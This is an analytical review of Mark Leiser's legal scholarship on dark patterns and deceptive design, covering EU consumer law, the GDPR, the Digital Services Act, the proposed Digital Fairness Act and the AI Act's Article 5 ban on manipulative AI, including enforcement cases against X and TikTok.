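# Mark Leiser on AI manipulation, dark patterns and the AI Act's prohibitions

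## Mark Leiser's career and early work on influence online, to 2022

Mark Leiser is a legal scholar who studies digital manipulation. He argues that European law covers tricks visible on a screen but misses manipulation built into the systems behind it. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which bans some manipulative uses of AI, could fill that gap, but Leiser thinks its wording is too vague.

Leiser earned a law degree (2010) and a doctorate (2018) at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow, taught at the London School of Economics and the University of Leicester, and became an assistant professor at Leiden Law School in July 2018. Leiser has also been a visiting professor at the Riga Graduate School of Law (RGSL) since 2019, and held a post at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam from 2022 to 2024. Sources differ on when the Leiden job ended. RGSL's profile of Leiser still lists it as current, and a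 Leiden University news item from April 2022, *Success for Leiser and Yang at BILETA*, lists Leiser as a member of staff. Leiser probably moved to Amsterdam later that year, and the RGSL profile is probably out of date.

Leiser now works as a consultant alongside the Riga post, according to *Dr Mark Leiser*, a profile on Deceptive Patterns, the website that the designer Harry Brignull founded to name and collect manipulative designs. Leiser handles law for the site and compiled its database of enforcement decisions with Cristiana Santos and Kosha Doshi. In *Deceptive Patterns*, the book that grew out of the site, Brignull thanks Leiser for help with the law. In 2023 and 2024 Leiser presented research to the British and Dutch consumer authorities, among others. The profile is good evidence of who heard the work but weaker evidence of what they did with it, because the site is describing one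 of its own team.

Brignull's original name for these designs was dark patterns. A dark pattern is a design that leads users into choices they would not otherwise have made, usually to the provider's benefit. Take an airline's booking page with travel insurance already ticked. A passenger who wants only the seat has to notice the box, realise that it costs money and untick it, and a passenger in a hurry pays. Nobody has lied, and the price may be there on the page. The design works because people tend to leave defaults alone. (EU consumer law entitles a passenger caught this way to a refund, so this is an easy case.)

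Leiser prefers the wider term "deceptive design", which also covers manipulation in the system architecture, meaning the code, data flows and algorithms that control what the interface shows and when. On the airline's site, an example would be software that ticks the box only for passengers whose past behaviour suggests they will miss it.

Four EU laws recur throughout Leiser's work. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 (UCPD) bans misleading and aggressive practices towards consumers. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act of 2022 (DSA) bans manipulative interfaces on online platforms. Article 5(1)(a) and (b) of the AI Act, in force since 2 February 2025, ban AI practices that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

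### Who can regulate behaviour online

Leiser's early work was about power over online behaviour in general, including the power that comes from design. In the handbook chapter *The role of non-state actors and institutions*, Leiser and Andrew Murray (2016) start from the textbook picture of regulation, in which an authority sets a standard, watches for departures from it and corrects them. Lawyers usually assume that the authority is the state. Leiser and Murray think this assumption fails for digital technology, because its markets are worldwide and many other bodies can do some of the same things.

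Leiser and Murray's theory draws mainly on the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who identified four forces that constrain behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture. Online, architecture means code, which Lessig considered the most important of the four because programmers can make an act impossible, while legislators can only forbid it. He called statutes "East Coast code", after Washington, and software "West Coast code", after Silicon Valley. Leiser and Murray divide the non-state actors who influence both kinds of code into businesses, multistate bodies such as the EU, private standard-setters such as ICANN (which manages internet domain names), and civil society groups.

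Internet providers are their best example. Under section 97A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, English courts can order a provider to block websites that infringe copyright. After the first two cases in 2011, providers opposed none of these orders and only negotiated the wording. In effect, film studios and record companies had made the providers enforce copyright for them. The British government also agreed with the major providers that they would filter pornography unless a customer opted in. Leiser and Murray criticise this arrangement for lacking the oversight and transparency of formal law. The filter works through a default, as the airline's insurance box does, so governments also use design to steer people.

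The chapter's other long case is Microsoft, which gave Internet Explorer away with Windows and raised the browser's market share from under 4% to nearly 97% in six and a half years. Leiser and Murray judge the American antitrust case a relative failure and the European Commission's a success, pointing to fines of €497 million, €860 million and €561 million and to Explorer's later fall to 9.5%. That fall is weak evidence of the Commission's success, because the shares are worldwide while the browser remedy applied only in Europe, and Google's Chrome and the spread of smartphones would probably have reduced Explorer's share anyway.

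In one sentence of the chapter, Leiser and Murray acknowledge that a regulator, or anyone else, might exploit biases in human judgement, but they set the subject aside because their interest is in technological actors. Leiser's later work on manipulation considers the two subjects together.

Leiser made the first substantial attempt in 2019 with *Regulating Computational Propaganda*, which examines automated political manipulation through bots, targeted advertisements and similar tools that spread deceptive messages. Much of the article covers the history of international rules on propaganda. Since the French Revolution, custom has obliged states not to send hostile propaganda across borders, but states never agreed on who was responsible for private propagandists. Napoleon declared in 1802 that every state must suppress them, but Britain rejected this. A League of Nations treaty of 1936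 required its members to stop both state and private actors from broadcasting false news, but it had no enforcement mechanism and collapsed with the Second World War.

After the Second World War, the United States and Britain wanted a free flow of information in which good ideas would drive out bad ones, while the Soviet Union wanted governments to be responsible for the media. Their compromise became Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which covers propaganda for war and incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. It does not cover propaganda that aims at a peaceful change of government, so a foreign campaign to set voters against each other can fall outside the rule that seems most relevant. Leiser partly attributes the weakness of today's response to this compromise.

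In the modern half of the argument, Leiser criticises the EU for relying on data protection law and on platforms to clean up content, when it could have regulated the advertisers, the advertisements or the psychological profiling that matches one to the other. Leiser borrows the principle of subsidiarity, the EU rule that decisions belong at the lowest level able to take them effectively, to map which actor should oversee what. Leiser finds that hardly anyone oversees deceptive political advertising. The EU has since moved in this direction with a 2024 regulation that requires labels on political advertising and restricts its targeting.

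Leiser also redefines "fake news" as content, publishing or advertising that is deceptive but looks authentic, exploits cognitive biases to advance a commercial or political agenda, and comes from a creator who does not submit to content regulation. This includes advertising, which definitions built around false news stories leave out, but Leiser admits that it could also cover satire. In one American study that Leiser cites, 90% of respondents had shared no stories from fake news sites on Facebook, which supports focusing on the systems that distribute fake news rather than on ordinary users. But the finding is little evidence of whether the messages changed anyone's vote, and the article's claim that voters were manipulated against their own rational interests depends on their having done so.

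### Consumer law as the better tool

Leiser also studied dark patterns, a smaller and more tractable version of the same problem. Most legal writing on them came from privacy lawyers, who asked whether a manipulative cookie banner could produce valid consent under the GDPR. In *Dark Patterns*, Leiser and Caruana (2021) looked instead at consumer protection law and found it better equipped to deal with them.

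Leiser and Caruana begin with definitions. Two American scholars, Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz, had defined dark patterns as user interfaces that knowingly confuse or manipulate people. Leiser and Caruana object that this definition omits patterns embedded in system architecture, an early version of Leiser's later central claim. Yet their own catalogue barely covers such patterns. Its nineteen entries, drawn from earlier studies, include repeated nagging, countdown timers, disguised advertisements and "confirmshaming" (a refusal button worded to make the user feel guilty), and almost all of them describe something a careful user could see. In 2021 they raised architecture as a point about definitions and offered little method for addressing it.

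They argue for consumer law partly because it defines fairness more precisely than the GDPR does. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a term the consumer could not negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. Under the UCPD, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to distort, the average consumer's economic behaviour. The GDPR requires fair processing but offers no comparable test.

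The rest of the case for consumer law concerns access to courts and remedies. The GDPR allows EU countries to let advocacy groups bring complaints without a mandate from an affected person but does not require it, whereas the consumer directives require countries to give consumer organisations a route to a court or authority. Leiser and Caruana add that consumer law offers more remedies, including damages and orders to stop using a contract term. The gap in collective enforcement has since narrowed, because the EU's directive on representative actions, which has applied since June 2023, lists the GDPR among the laws that qualified consumer bodies can enforce collectively.

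Leiser and Caruana argue that consumer law can cover tricks that extract data but no money, because personal data has economic value, a point the European Commission accepted in its guidance on the UCPD. On this reasoning, persuading someone to hand over data is a commercial practice. Italy's competition authority applied the same reasoning to Facebook. The company had pre-selected the broadest possible consent to sharing data with outside websites and apps, and users who tried to narrow it faced significant restrictions on what they could do. The authority found that this was undue influence and therefore an aggressive practice.

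For Leiser and Caruana, the decision shows that consumer law can apply to a default setting, but it is a weaker precedent than they suggest. Rome's administrative court annulled the finding of an aggressive practice in January 2020, and Italy's Council of State confirmed the annulment in March 2021. The courts left in place a separate finding that Facebook had misled people about its commercial use of their data.

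Leiser and Caruana also acknowledge that the Unfair Contract Terms Directive applies only where a contract exists. EU law lets each country decide whether exchanging data for a free service creates one, so someone who merely browses a site and sees its advertisements may have no contract to challenge. The UCPD does not have this limitation, which is one reason the discussion below relies mostly on it.

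### Using both regimes together

Leiser still saw a role for the GDPR. *'Dark Patterns'* (Leiser, 2020), a preprint that predates the article with Caruana, proposed "regulatory pluralism", meaning that regulators should use the strengths of one regime to make up for the weaknesses of the other. The finished chapter, *Dark patterns* (Leiser, 2022), keeps that conclusion.

Article 25 of the GDPR requires data protection by design. A company must build the data protection principles into its systems from the planning stage, so the duty covers the architecture as well as the interface. The GDPR is also strict about consent. A pre-ticked box does not count, and a regulator need not show that the user would have chosen differently without the tick.

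The GDPR's duty to design systems well depends on the regulation's underlying principles, including fairness, but the regulation gives engineers no definition of fairness. In Leiser's view, this lack of clarity weakens the GDPR as a tool against dark patterns. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, partly addressed this in 2022 with guidelines on deceptive design in social media, but these do not bind courts.

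Consumer law has a developed concept of fairness, and it applies whether or not a trick involves personal data. Its weakness is that, outside a short list of outright bans, someone has to show that the trick is likely to affect consumers' decisions. Suppose a fitness app pre-ticks a box giving permission to share heart-rate data and also buries its cancellation button. The GDPR deals easily with the pre-ticked box but is of little use against the buried button. The UCPD is well suited to the button, but applying it to the box would require an argument about the value of data and the effect of the tick.

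The obvious objection is that, under two regimes, two authorities apply different tests to the same consent screen and may reach different answers. Companies then pay for duplicate compliance, and each authority may wait for the other to act. Leiser and Caruana address the question of competence by citing a case about WhatsApp sharing data with Facebook, in which Italy's competition authority concluded that its review did not reduce the data protection authority's powers. That settles who may act, but it does not help a company that wants to know in advance what is lawful.

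Jakubek's (2026) thesis on the design of online choices supports this worry. Jakubek found that consumer law and the DSA together leave the law uncertain and in need of further legislation, and blamed both the DSA's drafting and ambiguous shifts in how the EU Court of Justice reads consumer law. That uncertainty is in the half of the system that Leiser regards as more developed. Pluralism can still be the right policy, since a gap in one law is a reason to want another. But adding a second law does not make the first clearer, and the case for combining them depends heavily on consumer law's fairness test being firm.

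### Seventeen patterns and the directive's test

Applying the UCPD to dark patterns requires linking designers' names for them to the directive's articles. Leiser did this with Wen-Ting Yang, who had written a master's thesis at Leiden under Leiser's supervision. Their article, *Illuminating Manipulative Design* (Leiser and Yang, 2023), reviews three established taxonomies, identifies seventeen common patterns and proposes a new classification consistent with the directive. It concentrates on two categories, "information asymmetry" and "free choice repression". An early version won the best paper award at BILETA, a British technology law conference, in 2022, and the article appeared in the *Loyola Consumer Law Review* the following year.

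The older taxonomies group patterns by what the designer does, such as sneaking, nagging or obstructing. The new labels describe the effect on the consumer and match the directive's two main prohibitions. Information asymmetry corresponds to misleading practices, where a trader gives false or deceptive information or hides something the consumer needs to know. Free choice repression corresponds to aggressive practices. *Legislation in the European Union*, a chapter of Brignull's *Deceptive Patterns*, describes these as harassment, coercion or undue influence that significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice.

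The "roach motel", a service that is easy to join and hard to leave, illustrates how the test works. A user might subscribe with one click but have to get through six screens of warnings and unlabelled links to cancel. The Norwegian Consumer Council brought a complaint of this kind against Amazon's Prime subscription.

A court or authority would look first at the directive's blacklist, which names practices that are unfair in all circumstances. The list includes falsely stating that an offer will last only a very limited time, so a fake countdown timer can be ruled unfair without proof of its effect. Obstructive cancellation is not on the list.

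The trader may have deceived consumers through a misleading omission if the sign-up page hid the cancellation procedure or described it too obscurely for an average consumer to understand. A trader who honestly described all six screens beforehand has a decent defence against this claim, and information asymmetry is then no longer an issue in the case.

The rules on aggressive practices fit better. Under Article 9, the decision-maker must consider any onerous or disproportionate barrier that a trader imposes on a consumer who wants to end a contract. The barrier must amount to harassment, coercion or undue influence, significantly impair freedom of choice, and be likely to cause a decision that the consumer would not otherwise have taken. Continuing to pay counts as such a decision, because the directive's definition of a transactional decision includes whether to exercise a contractual right.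 Six screens might meet this test and two probably would not, but the directive sets no number. If the claim fails under these rules, the general clause on professional diligence is a fallback.

The same subscription can therefore fall into either of Leiser and Yang's categories, depending on what the trader disclosed. This overlap is awkward in a taxonomy, but it helps enforcers see which facts to collect. The standard throughout is normally the average consumer, whom EU courts presume to be reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Leiser attacks this standard in his later books.

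The directive applies beyond what appears on the screen, because it defines a commercial practice broadly enough to cover any act or course of conduct connected with selling to consumers. That would seem to include software that lengthens the cancellation route only for customers it predicts will give up. This is hard to detect, because an investigator who opens a test account may get the shorter, two-screen version and close the case.

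## What regulators punish and what the Digital Services Act reaches

Leiser and Cristiana Santos, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, reviewed about 118 decisions by data protection, consumer and competition authorities to learn which dark patterns regulators find and punish. In *Dark Patterns, Enforcement, and the Emerging Digital Design Acquis* (2024), they report that the decisions covered many on-screen tricks but none of the algorithmic kind that worries Leiser most. (The "acquis" is the EU's name for its body of law.) They then ask whether the EU's newer digital laws, chiefly the Digital Services Act (DSA), could do better.

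### A survey of 118 decisions

The decisions go up to the end of January 2023. Data protection cases outnumber consumer cases because they were easier to find, many of them through GDPRhub, an online repository with summaries and machine translations. Leiser and Santos read the summaries to judge whether a case might involve a dark pattern, and used DeepL and Google Translate where the repository's English was not good enough. Regulators hardly ever used the term, and the pair knew of only one decision that did, an Italian one against the company Ediscom. Leiser and Santos therefore applied the label themselves, using their own expertise and the OECD's categories: nagging, obstruction, forced action, interface interference, sneaking, social proof and urgency.

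This is a sensible way to explore scattered material, but it cannot show how common any practice is. The paper does not aim to cover every decision, and it does not count how many of the 118 involved dark patterns.

They sort patterns into three tiers by how hard a pattern is to detect, not by how much harm it does. Anyone who looks can find a visible pattern. In a 2022 case against Apple, France's data protection authority objected that the settings allowed targeted advertising by default and that users had to go through many steps to switch it off. This pattern was visible because a patient user could have found and counted the steps.

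Darker patterns are still part of the interface, but finding them takes investigation. In 2016, Italy's competition authority acted against Edates, which bound customers to a premium subscription after a free trial without their knowledge. The sign-up page of such a service may look harmless, and an investigator has to read the terms closely or follow a customer past the end of the trial to find the charge.

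The darkest patterns lie in the system architecture, where users cannot see them. Leiser and Santos distinguish between deterministic and stochastic systems. A deterministic system follows fixed rules, so the same input always produces the same output. Suppose the airline's software ticked the insurance box for every passenger who had missed it on an earlier booking. The passenger could not see that rule, but an auditor with access to the code could. A stochastic system, often one that uses machine learning, may give different outputs for the same input, and even its developers may be unable to explain a particular result. Leiser and Santos think detecting manipulation in such a system requires inside information.

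The division between deterministic and non-deterministic patterns is less useful than it looks because it confuses randomness with opacity, which is the real problem for an auditor. A trained neural network can be opaque even if it returns the same answer every time, and a program that chooses between two prices at random can be easy to understand. The non-deterministic patterns also include "shadow profiling", which usually means building profiles of people who never signed up, although a system with fixed rules could do that too.

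### Why the darkest patterns are missing

Leiser and Santos infer that regulators concentrate on the interface and neglect the architecture. The decisions are consistent with that, but also with the darkest patterns being rare or the study's method having screened them out.

The article acknowledges that there is no substantial evidence that dark patterns personalised to individual weaknesses are widely used. Its conclusion accepts that the result may reflect a gap in the evidence or in enforcement capacity. This is hard to reconcile with its statement elsewhere that most dark patterns are built into the underlying code.

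The method probably matters too, because the pair selected practices that resembled known dark patterns, and the OECD's categories mostly describe what users see on a screen. A decision about an opaque profiling system might not have matched any of those categories. The sample also ends before August 2023, when the DSA's duties began to apply to the largest platforms.

It is unclear where the darker tier stops. In a Belgian case against the publisher Rossel, trackers loaded after users had withdrawn their consent, and the number of non-essential cookies sometimes rose when users tried to refuse them. In a Spanish case, the airline Vueling's website kept non-essential cookies in place after users clicked "reject all". Leiser and Santos class both as darker patterns, even though visitors could see only a refusal button that seemed to work and the deception lay in the code behind it.

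The article's own example of a darkest pattern also involves code that ignores a refusal. Google kept storing time-stamped location data after users had turned location tracking off in their privacy settings, and in November 2022 it agreed to pay nearly $392 million to settle a case brought by American states. If this counts as a darkest pattern at Google, it ought to count at Rossel and Vueling as well, which would mean that European regulators had already dealt with some of the darkest patterns by 2023. These were simple ones, and none of the decisions seems to involve software that studies a person and adapts its pressure to suit them, so the article's finding still holds in a narrower form.

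The Google case also suggests that the main difficulty is discovery. Once outsiders knew what the code did, ordinary consumer protection law was enough to get a large settlement. Discovery is much harder when the pattern varies from person to person. An investigator would need to send many automated visitors with different profiles and compare what each of them saw. Any difference might come from targeting, but it might equally come from a routine trial of two page designs, the time of day or chance. The investigator would then have to connect the pattern to a change in somebody's behaviour.

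Leiser and Santos recommend that regulators bring in computer scientists, and their evidence supports this better than it supports the case for new prohibitions. Santos later co-wrote *Leveraging interdisciplinary methods for evidence collection in enforcement* (Gunawan, Gray and colleagues, 2025), which uses dark patterns as a case study in how to collect evidence that enforcers can use.

### What Article 25 covers

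Article 25(1) of the DSA bars online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Leiser and Santos doubt it will achieve much.

One reason is that Article 25 binds only online platforms, meaning services that store information for their users and spread it to the public. This covers social networks and marketplaces but not an airline that sells its own seats, so the insurance box is outside Article 25 however manipulative it is. They point out that empirical studies find dark patterns across websites and apps generally.

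Article 25(2) exempts practices that the UCPD or the GDPR already covers. Almost every dark pattern that researchers have identified involves either personal data or a consumer transaction, so the article could apply to very little. The pair suggest that infinite scroll, autoplay, nagging and practices between businesses might remain. But infinite scroll may be exempt too, because the UCPD applies to "transactional decisions", which the EU's Court of Justice interprets broadly, and continuing to scroll might count as one. The scope of the exemption also depends on whether a practice is "covered" only when the older law bans it or whenever it falls within that law's scope. On the second reading, a platform could defend itself under the DSA by arguing that its practice falls within the scope of consumer law.

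The article's terms are also vague. The DSA does not define manipulation, and it is unclear whether a regulator should judge a design by its effect on an average user or a vulnerable one.

Leiser and Santos's objection to the word "interface" is the one most closely tied to Leiser's larger argument. They think Article 25 is aimed at the classic graphical interface and leaves out personalised nudges, voice assistants and virtual reality. The legal text only partly supports them. The DSA defines an online interface as "any software", including websites, parts of websites and apps. Recommender systems and voice assistants are both software. The verb "operate" in Article 25 also fits what a system does while it is running.

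But the examples in Article 25(3) all concern things a user can see: giving one choice more prominence, asking again for a decision the user has already made, and making a service harder to leave than to join. Recital 67, part of the law's explanatory preamble, refers to an interface's "structure, design or functionalities". The pair accept that "functionalities" might cover algorithms and data practices, but they think judges would have to interpret the word creatively. They think the Digital Markets Act, which binds the largest "gatekeeper" companies, and the Data Act, which covers data from connected products, were also written with interfaces in mind but could similarly extend to the architecture.

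In his solo article on the AI Act, from the same year, Leiser says more firmly that the DSA covers only the interface. The joint article's more cautious position is easier to defend, because "any software" is hard to limit to what the software displays. But a company facing a fine would have a respectable argument for the narrow reading, and Leiser is right that a legislature worried about architecture could have mentioned it explicitly.

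### X's blue checkmarks

The first test of Article 25 was a case against X, formerly Twitter. When the European Commission opened proceedings in December 2023, Leiser and Santos described the alleged pattern as false social proof, because X had presented celebrities such as Stephen King as paying subscribers when they were not. In its December 2025 decision, the Commission relied on a simpler argument, finding the blue tick deceptive because anyone could pay for "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who they were (SCL, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, 2025).

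Only part of X's €120 million fine was for deceptive design. The rest was for an inadequate advertising repository and obstacles to researchers' access to public data. X had 60 working days to tell the Commission what it would do about the blue tick, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

The decision shows that the Commission can use Article 25 despite the exemption. One likely reason is that people who trust an impostor because of a tick are not necessarily buying anything, so it is harder to say that consumer law already covers the practice. The case otherwise fits the pattern in the 118 decisions, since the tick is on the screen and an investigator could test it by buying one. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2025) argued that changing the tick would not improve trust and safety, and that this was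 therefore not the DSA's big enforcement moment.

Leiser and Santos had urged regulators to name dark patterns in their decisions and publicise the details, so that other companies would know what to expect. The Commission did not publish its decision on X. According to Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, the decision became public because the Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives released it at the end of January 2026.

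### TikTok's recommender system

The Commission's cases against TikTok go much further into the app's architecture. On 6 February, the Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender system (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In its preliminary view, TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It also considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. The Commission suggested disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks and adapting the recommender.

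On 6 November 2026, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding about TikTok's recommender, following a separate one on children's safety. The more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it the feed supplies. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how this can draw people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image, with particular risks for minors and vulnerable adults.

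TikTok rejects both the February and the November findings. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the company's spokesperson called the February finding "categorically false and entirely meritless". Dittmer (2026) reports in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that TikTok responded to the November finding by complaining that the Commission had misrepresented the platform's architecture. Neither finding is a final decision, so neither yet shows that the Commission can win such a case.

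The Commission's two findings do show that the DSA covers more than what users see. The Commission framed both around risk assessment and mitigation, the subject of Articles 34 and 35, and did not rely on Article 25 in its announcements. Articles 34 and 35 apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess risks from the design or functioning of their services and related systems, "including algorithmic systems", so it covers recommender systems without a broad reading of the word "interface".

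Leiser and Santos partly foresaw this. They discussed the risk duties as a possible tool against deceptive design and quoted a recital on interfaces that may stimulate behavioural addictions. But they misplaced their emphasis, expecting the DSA's treatment of architecture to depend on creative interpretation when provisions they covered more briefly offered a clearer route.

The investigation also bears on their claim about inside information. The Commission examined TikTok's risk reports, internal data and documents, so a regulator with the right powers can obtain such information. Outsiders can still test what a feed shows. Dittmer describes how Amnesty International's researchers found that a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream that included suicidal content in less than an hour. That kind of test can show what a feed does without access to its code, but not why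 the system behaves that way or how many real users have the same experience.

The Digital Services Act still leaves large gaps. An airline with a manipulative booking system is not a very large platform, so Articles 34 and 35 do not apply to it, and neither does Article 25. Even with a very large platform, the Commission has to show that a systemic risk was poorly assessed or poorly controlled, which is different from showing that a design deceived someone. TikTok is accused of harming wellbeing, but a recommender that quietly steered adults towards more expensive products would be a harder case, although it might fall under the effects on consumer protection that Article 34 lists.

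The same duties cover coordinated disinformation. In 2019, Leiser complained that the EU relied on platforms to clean up content instead of regulating advertising and profiling. The DSA partly answers that criticism, because the largest platforms must consider how their recommender and advertising systems contribute to such risks, but the platforms still make the first assessment. Dittmer similarly complains that enforcement in general is slow and relies on companies' own reports, so regulators have to prove a breach without sufficiently clear standards.

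### The Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed clearer standards in the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The Act would replace the UCPD with a regulation that applies directly in every EU country and add a chapter on digital practices. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on the proposal.

Article 10 would ban interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the wording comes from Article 25 of the DSA but would apply to every trader with an online interface. This would remove the two limits on scope that Leiser and Santos criticised, since the ban would cover the airline and would not exempt practices that already fall under consumer law. The word "likely" should also help enforcers, who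 would not need to find a customer the design had deceived.

The proposal includes a blacklist of designs that are unfair in all circumstances. A leaked draft listed ten, according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026). The Commission could add to the list without new legislation, which partly addresses the worry in the 2024 article that specific rules would soon be out of date. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), Sibony, Esposito, Santos and colleagues welcome this power and want it to cover the whole blacklist, including offline practices. They also note that the proposal would confirm that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. That would settle whether consumer law can apply to infinite scroll.

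The proposal is less of an advance on system architecture. The Commission's 2024 working paper on consumer law, which laid the groundwork for the proposal, included "system architecture" in its definition of dark patterns, as Leiser had wanted since 2021. The phrase is a standard engineering term, so its use is not evidence that Leiser influenced the Commission. But the proposal's general ban, in Article 10, returns to "online interfaces", so the old argument about the word "interface" could continue under the new law.

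Other articles of the proposal deal with the systems more directly. One subject is addictive design. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) observes that the proposal and the proposed KIDS Act on children's online safety are the first EU legislative texts to use that term in their operative parts. The proposal would also restrict advertising and pricing based on profiling. But the pricing ban would apply only where a trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable, and only where harm is reasonably likely. Traders would have no duty to collect extra data to find out whether a consumer is a minor or vulnerable. If a company's software learned to charge anxious people more without labelling them as vulnerable, the company might say it didn't know they were.

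Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), writing for the campaign group European Digital Rights in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes the new prohibitions but argues that the whole approach still asks too much of users. The omission most relevant to Leiser's argument concerns advertising. In its impact assessment, the Commission had favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the relevant article contains no such ban. The proposed rule covers only advertising that profiles known minors or uses sensitive categories of data such as health. The closest existing EU provision to the missing ban is Article 5 of the AI Act, with its requirement of significant harm.

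## The 2024 critique of the AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act applies to airlines as well as platforms, and to what an AI system does in the background as well as what it shows on screen, so it looks like the law Leiser had been asking for. In *Psychological Patterns and Article 5 of the AI Act* (2024), Leiser sees that potential but argues that the article's wording is too vague to fulfil it. Leiser worked from a leaked draft before the EU published the Act, which explains some of the paper's mistakes.

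### Five kinds of psychological pattern

"Psychological patterns" is Leiser's name for AI-driven deceptive design that works on users' psychology through the system architecture, roughly the "darkest" tier of the earlier work with Santos. Leiser sorts the techniques into five categories:

- **Sensory manipulation** works on what people see and hear. A system might detect that a user is bored and play an imperceptible sound to prolong the session.
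- **Algorithmic manipulation** controls which content people get and how fast. A site might respond more slowly when someone tries to opt out.
- **Behavioural conditioning** shapes habits through feedback. A system might learn that a user responds better to rewards than to penalties, and time its rewards accordingly.
- **System dependency and control** makes a service hard to do without. Deliberate breaks in service could hook users in the way that unpredictable payouts hook gamblers.
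- **Structural manipulation** exploits unequal access to information and power. A platform might withhold data or features from some users to press them into paying.

The categories overlap, and Leiser puts several techniques in two of them. A bigger problem is that some techniques don't require AI, while Article 5 applies only to AI systems. Proprietary formats, for example, locked customers in long before machine learning. Leiser also lists lock-in among the techniques that operate "beyond consciousness", although people usually know when they cannot move their photos to another service.

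The main experiment that Leiser describes is by Maurits Kaptein and colleagues. Participants answered a questionnaire that measured how susceptible they were to different kinds of persuasion. They then received text messages meant to help them snack less, and reported their snacking by text. Those whose messages matched their profiles cut down more than the others. Leiser calls the decrease significant but does not give its size or the number of participants.

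The result supports the idea that tailoring makes persuasion more effective. It is weaker evidence that tailoring can turn people against their own interests, because the participants reported their own snacking and the programme encouraged a healthy goal. Participants could also read the messages, even if they did not realise that they contained persuasion techniques.

The evidence for subliminal influence is weaker still. In their joint article, Leiser and Santos cite a meta-analysis that found that subliminal stimuli have a negligible effect. Hidden stimuli that an AI system adapts to each person might have a larger effect, but Leiser offers no experiment that shows this. If they don't, a ban confined to subliminal techniques would protect people from very little.

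### What Article 5 requires

Leiser draws six conditions from Article 5(1)(a), all of which a regulator must establish:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group.
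4. The distortion appreciably impairs the ability to make an informed decision.
5. The person or group makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
6. That decision causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm to the person, someone else or a group.

Article 5(1)(b) sets four conditions. Someone must market or use an AI system; the system must exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation; the exploitation must have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour; and the distortion must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A lender's software that showed confusing figures to people with dyscalculia might meet all four if it led them to take on ruinous loans.

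Both lists match the published Act except for one word. Leiser quotes as final a text of (a) that covers "likely" harm, as does a draft in *AI Act* (2023), a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The enacted version, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces, uses "reasonably likely".

Leiser attributes that qualifier to the Council, which represents national governments, and thinks it could have lowered the threshold. Under the European Commission's later interpretation, it matters whether a company could have foreseen the harm and tried to prevent it, which gives companies a defence.

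Leiser's drafting history is reliable on the Commission's 2021 proposal, which banned only subliminal techniques and covered only physical or psychological harm. It is less reliable on the later stages, because it describes the Council as keeping Parliament's broader list of techniques and changing its standard of likelihood. The paper's own footnotes date the Council's text to November 2022 and Parliament's to June 2023, so the Council could not have been editing Parliament's version. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, credits Parliament's amendments with adding manipulative and deceptive techniques, and with adding socio-economic vulnerability to Article 5(1)(b).

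The European Union amended Article 5 in July 2026 but left points (a) and (b) unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). A provider can break them if a system's "design, training, architecture", capabilities or functions make such output foreseeable and reproducible, and the safeguards are inadequate. Article 5 now mentions architecture, but not in its rules on manipulation.

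### Leiser's objections and the Commission's answers

Leiser objects first to the phrase "beyond a person's consciousness". The Act does not define where conscious influence ends, and a regulator would struggle to prove that someone had crossed that line. The criticism is fair, but Leiser overstates how much the ban depends on this phrase. Several passages contradict Leiser's own second condition by treating subliminality as essential. One says that a practice must be both subliminal and harmful before the ban applies.

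*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, confirm that the ban can apply to a technique that is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive, and that it need not be all three. Being visible therefore does not by itself exempt advertising that draws on biometric data, as Leiser fears it might. The Commission adds that the ban covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist.

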